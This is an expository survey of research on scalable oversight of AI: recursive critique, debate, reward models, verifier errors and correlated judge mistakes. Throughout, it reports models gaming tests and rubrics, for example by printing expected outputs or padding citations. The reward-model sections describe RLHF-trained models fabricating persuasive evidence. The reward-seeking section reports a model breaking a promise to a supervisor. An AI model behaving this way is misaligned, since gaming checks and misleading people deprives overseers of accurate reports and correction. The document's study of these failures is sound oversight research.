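Some critiques are hard to judge. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critique of a critique is easier still. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese school, university and civil service exams. Some participants answered directly. Others compared two people's answers and reasoning, then gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two of these comparisons and judged them.

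On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques, and 94% for a third level of critique. Accuracy also improved at each level on the other tasks, usually in less time.

The later participants could draw on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared their results with majority votes that took roughly the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by four percentage points in mathematics and by nearly three on visual puzzles. On the other three tasks, the advantage was about one point or less. Each task had only 64 questions, so a single question was worth more than one point. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from combining several people's judgements.

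The researchers then gave the same participants harder questions, with answers and critiques from two Qwen language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | AI's first answers | People answering alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 46 | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
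| Mathematics, 72B model | 63 | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B model | 52 | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B model | 66 | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People improved most from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four settings, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered accuracy in three. Most of these differences amount to only a few questions, so they do not show that each extra level of critique makes the task easier.

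AI models working without people gained little from the extra levels of critique. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B was right 55.5% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time when both answers were wrong. Extra levels will not help much if each one starts from the same mistake.

### Debate

In a *debate*, two advocates defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Each advocate has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge sees objections to both answers. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Supporters of debate assume that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

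For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but could see short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which they heard from an adviser instead. When GPT-4 was the debater or adviser, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

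In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies with human advisers, 52% of judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. More skill could help honest debaters avoid these omissions, but it might also make advisers better at obscuring evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with AI debaters. Human judges who had not read the story were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. When other models acted as judges, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

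In both experiments, the judge could rely on genuine quotations from a text that only the debaters had read, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing the right passages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Its 507 human participants chose between a true and a false claim about little-known scientific and technological developments, and most groups then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

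In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the single-adviser group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, and tossing a coin would have brought them to about 50%. Their final accuracy was still higher than that, and across the wider sample of people who read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time.

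Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a stronger model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither was true in the other two pairings, one of which had gpt-oss-20B as the judge. In a review of that model's correct verdicts, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the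 critique as if it were testimony.

In the three successful pairings, the critic's opening statement alone helped as much as a full debate. Someone who wants a single verdict may therefore need only an answer, one independent critique and a judge who checks it. This is still a hypothesis, though a promising one, because the evidence comes from only five pairings, none with human judges.

### Persuasive false critiques

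Saunders and colleagues concede that misleading critiques of good answers may be indistinguishable from good critiques of bad ones. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which CriticGPT made two specific complaints about an encryption program, one about a software library's name and one about a missing security check. They note that at least one complaint is invented, but a reader without experience of encryption would struggle to tell which. If false critiques are as easy to write as true ones, critiques might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

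One reply is that a false critique also has to survive a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If these rates are *a* and *b*, simple addition gives an upper limit:

P(person accepts a false critique) ≤ a + b

Suppose a claimed bug comes with a failing input. Running the program almost never confirms a bug that isn't there, so *a* might be 1%, and a careful programmer might misread the result 2% of the time. At most 3% of false critiques would succeed, however well the model wrote them. For a claim that a summary has an unfair tone, *a* might be 40%, and the objection would be strong. The numbers are made up, but the comparison shows why a reader should prefer a critique with a failing input to one with a long explanation.

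Supporters of debate reply that an opponent can expose a false critique. Khan and colleagues' results support this when the opponent can point to a genuine quotation. Argument alone seems less dependable. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after a debate. A judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Theorists of debate also worry about *obfuscated arguments*, which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

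False critiques may also do less damage than missed flaws. Elasky and colleagues argue that when a verdict serves as a reward in training, approving a wrong answer teaches the model bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The critics in their experiments approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections. Their argument applies less well to software developers, who tend to bypass a tool that raises many false alarms.

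A critique can mislead by what it selects, even if every statement in it is true. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a research paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but we would expect a narrower range if the critique had directed everyone to the same issues. People may also favour critiques that match what they already believe, a risk that *Confirmation bias* (2025) considers in scalable oversight.

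The objection therefore holds for critiques that people cannot check, but it is much weaker for those that come with evidence they can check. A practical response is to require this evidence wherever the task allows it, for example a failing input for each bug and a quotation for each factual error. This rule would make the critic leave out real flaws that it could not demonstrate. A newsroom or software team could put such complaints in a separate list, so that readers know they are relying on the critic's judgement.

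### Answers written to be checked

The producer can also make checking easier. An answer that gives a page number for each claim takes less time to check than one that gives only a list of books, and a calculation with every step written out is easier to check than a bare result. Michael and colleagues used the same idea when they marked genuine quotations, so the judge did not have to wonder whether a debater had made them up.

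In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. According to Elasky and colleagues, the training used a competitive game, in repeated rounds, to get models to produce solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. If a much weaker model can follow a solution, there is some hope that a person can too.

But Elasky and colleagues point out that this method rewards clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. Clear reasoning helps if it exposes mistakes, since a wrong step is easier to find on its own line than in the middle of a paragraph. But the method could do harm if the producer learned to write wrong steps that look right to the verifier. An answer that is easy to check can also leave something out. A summary could give the correct page number for every sentence but omit all the qualifications in the safety review, and a reader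 who checked each reference would find no error.

### AI code review in use

Software teams already use AI critiques in everyday work, and code suits these critiques well because developers can often test a complaint by running the program. Developers acted on just over half of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer, but that figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct, because a developer may make a harmless change in response to a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one because the bug is minor.

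*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics check code from other AI agents before a user sees the result. The critics found something to correct in 392 work sessions, almost always in the code and occasionally in a chart. In 344 of those sessions (87.8%), the system reached an agreed result through repeated correction. As with detectors, critics may agree only because they share a mistake.

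Most of the errors that reached users were ones the critics could not have found in the code. Some programs worked but did not do what the user had meant. Others produced acceptable results in a style the user disliked, or failed in special cases that required knowledge the critics lacked. To find such errors, a critic would need to know more about the user's wishes or field.

The operators could not count false rejects, because when a critic rejects a draft, the agent writes another and nobody finds out whether the first was good. A developer who receives a mistaken comment can at least read it and object. In the automated system, a false critique wastes computing time and may lead the agent to replace good code with worse, without anyone seeing it.

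## Reward models and the effect of training against a verifier

A code critic that wrongly approves a draft lets one bad program through, but when a reward model wrongly approves an answer during training, the training algorithm adjusts the language model to give more answers like it. The verifier's errors therefore affect what it checks next, and they can become far more common even though the verifier stays the same.

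### From comparisons to a score

Engineers usually start from an existing language model and add a part that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Contractors compare pairs of answers, and the engineers fit the model so that differences in r predict which answer people chose:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A's chance is 73% if it scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. Fitting means adjusting the model to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

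Developers then use r to improve the answers of the language model, called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to each prompt, and only the one with the highest score is kept.

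The developers ask contractors to judge a sample of answers, often in a few minutes each, and then rely on the reward model to predict what the contractors would have chosen for the rest. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), separates three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what reward it earns in training. If a reward model overvalues long answers and people do not, someone who reads a few of the results will notice. But if people are swayed by a confident tone, the reward model learns to favor it too, and reading the results may not reveal the problem.

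### Why a good test score does not last

Suppose a set of tests checks programs written by a language model. Out of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct and pass, 390 are wrong and fail, and 10 are wrong but pass because they just print the expected outputs. The tests are right about 99% of the programs. Training the model to pass these tests makes passing programs more likely, and printing the expected outputs may be easier to learn than solving the problem. If the model ends up printing them every time, the same tests are wrong about every program.

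This is a worse distribution shift than the one detectors face when a new generator comes out, because training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. A new generator would match a detector's weaknesses only by chance.

Selection makes scores misleading even when there is no trick to find. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, then on average

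quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and an answer that scores four points above average is only two points better. Developers will see a smaller improvement than the scores suggest, but choosing higher-scoring answers does no harm, because they are still better on average. Quality can fall as scores rise only if some bad answers score well for a systematic reason, like the ten programs that printed the expected outputs.

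### More acceptance, fewer correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for verifiers that simply accept or reject. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of tests, replaces the reward model. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only errors are false accepts, which they call *hacks*. The probability of acceptance is then

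p = p_G + p_H

where p_G is the probability that an answer is correct and accepted, and p_H the probability that it is wrong but accepted. Training raises p and takes no account of how it divides. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show what can happen to 100 answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (p_G) | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong but accepted (p_H) | 10 | 50 |
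| Wrong and rejected | 40 | 10 |
| All accepted (p) | 60 | 90 |
| Verdicts that are right | 90 | 50 |

A developer sees the reward rise from 0.60 to 0.90, while the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 40%. The verifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, even though it would still give every answer the same verdict as before.

Correctness does not always fall when hacks increase, because training also turns some rejected answers into correct ones. If q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, correctness falls when

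p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

At the start of the example, p is 0.60 and q is about 0.17. If one round of training raises p by two percentage points, that adds about 1.7 points of correct answers. If q rises by four points in the same round, the shift towards hacks removes about 2.4 points. The reward has then gone up, while correctness has fallen by a little under one point.

Moya and colleagues identify two reasons for q to grow. First, hacks that are already common earn much of the reward, so training reinforces them more. Second, what a policy learns from correct answers can increase hacks even more than it increases correct answers. If correct answers tend to sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks sound more confident still, a policy that learns to sound confident will produce more of both, but especially hacks.

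In the simulations, the outcome depended heavily on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so a developer who checked the answers early would have seen real improvement but been wrong to expect it to last.

The researchers also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that answers are correct. The size of the effect is no guide to ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately made cheating easy and even included hacks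 among the examples the model first learned from.

Their most general result is that no one can reliably find such errors from the training record alone. Two cases can have identical prompts, answers and verdicts even though some accepted answers are wrong in only one of them. Any test that uses only the record will flag errors equally often in both. Relying on such a test is like Roxanne's attempt to establish that her fuel gauge was reliable by reading it.

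### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured the pattern for reward models in 2022. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

They measured how far selection had moved the answers from those of the starting model using d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score R closely followed these formulas:

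- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how strongly further optimisation reduces them. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would give a higher proxy score but lose about a third of the true gain. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to derive it.

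Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons, which would help a developer decide how many labels to buy. Training without a reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

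The gold model was right by definition, so these curves measure only the gap between a reward model and its labellers. They leave out answers that fool the labellers.

### Rubrics and a stronger panel

Developers increasingly train models on *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This looks safer than a single score for overall quality because people can read what the policy is supposed to do.

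In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers the model gave before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger one agreed on 92% of each.

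At regular intervals, the researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected credit that the policy had just started to receive for a criterion. With the weak verifier, the share of new credits rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Over the runs, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, a much bigger difference than one would expect from the agreement figures.

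About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires an answer to name a side effect and advise calling a doctor, the verifier might give credit to an answer that only names the side effect. Another fifth went to answers that matched only the criterion's topic. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so the stronger one seems to have had the same kinds of weaknesses, but fewer of them.

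The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the panel can still be wrong. A bigger limitation is that it used the same rubrics as the verifier. When other judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the model from before training, even to the one trained with the stronger verifier. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics gave points for desirable content and took none away for undesirable content, so a long answer with several mistakes could score very well. The verifier applied the rubrics fairly accurately, but they left out much of what makes an answer good.

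### Training against an exact answer

A panel of models can be wrong, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true score. Access rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards citing those features and penalises citing others.

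The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on this exact score and on several degraded versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start of every run. Where the table gives two figures for one setting, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The exact score, but with one access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
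| The exact score, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 |
| The exact score, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| The exact score, with 30% random errors per feature | 0.641 |
| Only the right decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Citing features that are sufficient to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

A model can satisfy the last verifier by citing nearly every feature, since a list of all ten is always sufficient. The model learned to do this, and in one late example it cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The explanations' word count did not increase, so a length check would have missed the extra features.

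The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, because the model almost always got the decision right. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The verifier with a missing rule got the scores wrong but did no damage, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and reinforcement learning depends mostly on the ranking.

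These runs help explain why a verifier's error rate is a poor guide to the harm it does in training. In a check made before training, the verifier with 30% random errors preferred the worse of two explanations 31% of the time, and the one that rewarded sufficiency did so 21% of the time, yet they ended up doing similar damage. In the original experiments, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too generously did more than twice as much harm as those that scored too harshly. This fits the argument by Elasky and colleagues that approving a wrong answer is worse in training than rejecting a right one.

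The opposite can happen when errors are random. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics by Ryo Mitsuhashi and colleagues, in which randomly injected false rejects did more damage than random false accepts. The two findings are compatible if the damage depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. The policy can learn to add features if the verifier passes every explanation that has enough of them, but it has no pattern to learn if the verifier passes one wrong answer in ten at random.

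In ten repeat runs on other hardware, with different models and settings, the verifier that rewarded sufficiency always did some damage, and the damage was clear in seven. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### Learning what the grader wants

A policy might learn a separate trick for each verifier, or it might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

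To test whether a model follows its automatic grader or its users, the researchers made two copies of the model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set describes a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader over the users. The researchers used training documents instead of a prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test.

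They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later stages sided with the grader more, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some evaluations and small or mixed on others. Results changed comparatively little across the stages when the documents put two of those other parties in conflict with each other.

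In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late model only under the second condition would have found it more honest than the early one. But the late model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, so the test result would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

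Højmark and colleagues examined whether later models simply absorb invented documents better, along with several other explanations, and concluded that none accounted for the change. The flatter results for the other parties also count against better absorption, which should have increased the models' response to those parties too. The method also gave sensible results on models with a known tendency. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. However, the change was measured across unfinished stages of a single training run, and the released o3 had further training.

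### Did training teach models to mislead people?

People can notice when a list has eight features and three would do. It would be more worrying if training produced wrong answers that get high reward and that people also accept. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. They compared these verdicts on a model's outputs before and after training with human feedback or, for programs, with a reward designed to imitate how people check.

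| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in question difficulty do not explain them. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness does not explain the result.

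The study became a common citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training setup was unusual. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The policy received fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000, and in 86–88% of cases that was not enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

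They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward and correctness rose together. When they withheld the stories again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of reward rising as correctness fell did not return. This doesn't fit well with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the pattern. Something about the older language model or the other settings must have contributed.

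Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that many companies also shorten texts in training and that real supervisors do not have time to read long sources either. The second point has some force, but a supervisor who skims an article still has more information than a reward model that was never given it. The original paper had also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

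In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the limits on length affected about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore still reasonable evidence that training on shallow checks can produce errors that people miss when they make similar checks. The story results apply to a narrower situation, in which neither the producer nor the verifier has what it needs to find the right answer, so training can reward only persuasive argument.

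### What the remedies leave open

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a common safeguard that penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping sooner. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the reward keeps rising even after performance starts to fall. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, Mahmoud and colleagues' weakly supervised model performed best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still at or near its highest.

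Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that does not need a panel. They compare the probability the policy assigns to certain answers when it can see the rubric and when it cannot. The gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric asks for, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the best point according to the panel. Moya and colleagues proved that no such signal can work for every possible pattern of errors. One may still work for the patterns that usually occur, but a developer would need some outside check to know whether theirs is one of them. Even stopping at the best point only limits the loss from using a weak verifier. The weakly supervised model's best HealthBench score was 0.293, while the model trained with the stronger verifier reached 0.316 and was still improving.

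Developers can also train several reward models and use, for example, the lowest score, so that a bad answer has to score well on all of them. If three reward models each pass a certain kind of bad answer one time in ten, independently, all three will pass it one time in a thousand. But reward models trained on the same comparisons may share their mistakes, as similar detectors may. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the title of a 2024 paper, cited by Moya and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

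Retraining the verifier addresses the shift more directly. Contractors judge the policy's latest answers, and the new comparisons train the reward model to give lower scores to new tricks that the contractors can see. But if they accept nearly half of the wrong programs, as the students did after training, many of the new labels will train the reward model to reward wrong programs. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a reward-seeking model may learn only that the grader now punishes the behaviour in this setting, and continue it where it expects no grader.

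An alternative is to put more effort into fewer labels. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses by revealing the true answer, and used the results to push the policy away from hacks without slowing the rise in acceptance. The final share of correct answers was 97.2% when every accepted response was audited, 95.2% when only a quarter were, and 2.2% without audits. Such audits look like the best use of scarce expert time, provided the experts can tell which answers are right. In this task a program could supply the answer, but for a medical question or a long report, the audit would itself be a difficult judgement.

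Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing the verifier before training starts, by giving it pairs of answers whose true ranking is known and checking whether it ranks them correctly. In their experiments, this test predicted fairly well which verifiers would cause trouble. However, it covers only the tricks that someone thought to include, such as padding, and a policy may find others.

The last remedy is to train only on tasks with a dependable automatic check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, note that some of the clearest successes of AI in research came from pairing a generator with such a check, above all in formal proof. Much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked this way. Tests for code are also less dependable than the word "verifiable" suggests. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Shreshth Rajan that found that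 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, accept an incorrect solution. A proof checker would not make that kind of mistake, but an incomplete specification still lets through programs like the sorter that returns an empty list. A policy trained against that specification would get full reward for such a program, even though a programmer might never write it.

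## Independence of the verifier from what it checks

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the example of a man who reads a surprising headline and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to confirm it. The second copy adds no evidence, because it would carry the headline whether or not the story was true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* sets this example beside the principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

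A second copy of a newspaper doesn't help check a story in the first, even if the paper is very accurate. A rival paper might not help either, because both may have printed the same news agency's report. A less accurate local paper would help if it had sent its own reporter.

Two verifiers make *independent errors* if learning that one has missed a fault does not change the chance that the other has missed it too. Independence differs from accuracy, which is how often each verifier is right, and from organisational separation, where different companies or teams run the verifiers. Separation protects against conflicts of interest, but two companies can still train similar models on similar data.

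### What shared errors cost

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two verifiers fail together:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that each verifier misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% of faults, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

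| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 (always the same faults) | 10% | 0% |

The same arithmetic applies to a producer and its verifier. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and a second model, which also gets 10% wrong, checks each answer by working out its own. Suppose also that whenever both are wrong, they give the same answer. If their errors are independent, 1% of all answers are wrong and pass the check, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5%.

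The verifier would be 90% accurate on a test of randomly chosen questions in both cases, although in the second it catches fewer than half of this producer's mistakes. The correlated verifier might even seem better, because it would disagree with the producer on only 9% of questions instead of 18%.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the gap is large.

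More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. In the smaller of Kim's two collections, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Either model would have provided almost no independent check on the other, even though they came from different companies.

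Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, as one would expect if the key were wrong and the models right. But Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.28 between models' errors on curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes, so bad keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

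Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which a formula from survey statistics converts into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Judges' errors tend to overlap on hard items, but differences in difficulty explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models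 from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Judges that favour their own kind

A model that judges answers can also err in favour of its own, which researchers call *self-preference*. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines this as a model rating its own text above other text that human annotators consider equally good. This bias is hard to identify because a strong model's answers are often better.

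Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better or because of bias. They used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers, and gave the judging models pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. The second matters more to someone who wants a verifier to catch the model's mistakes.

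Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that LLM judges that seem to favour their own answers are mostly failing on questions they cannot solve. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' preference for other models' wrong answers accounted for all but about 10% of the measured self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong mathematics answers by an extra 20 percentage points, though this result comes from only 20 questions.

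This result changes the remedy more than the risk, because the person relying on the verdict accepts a wrong answer either way. If the judge favoured its own work, an unrelated model of equal ability would be a better judge. But replacing a judge that cannot solve the question helps only if the new one can solve questions the first can't.

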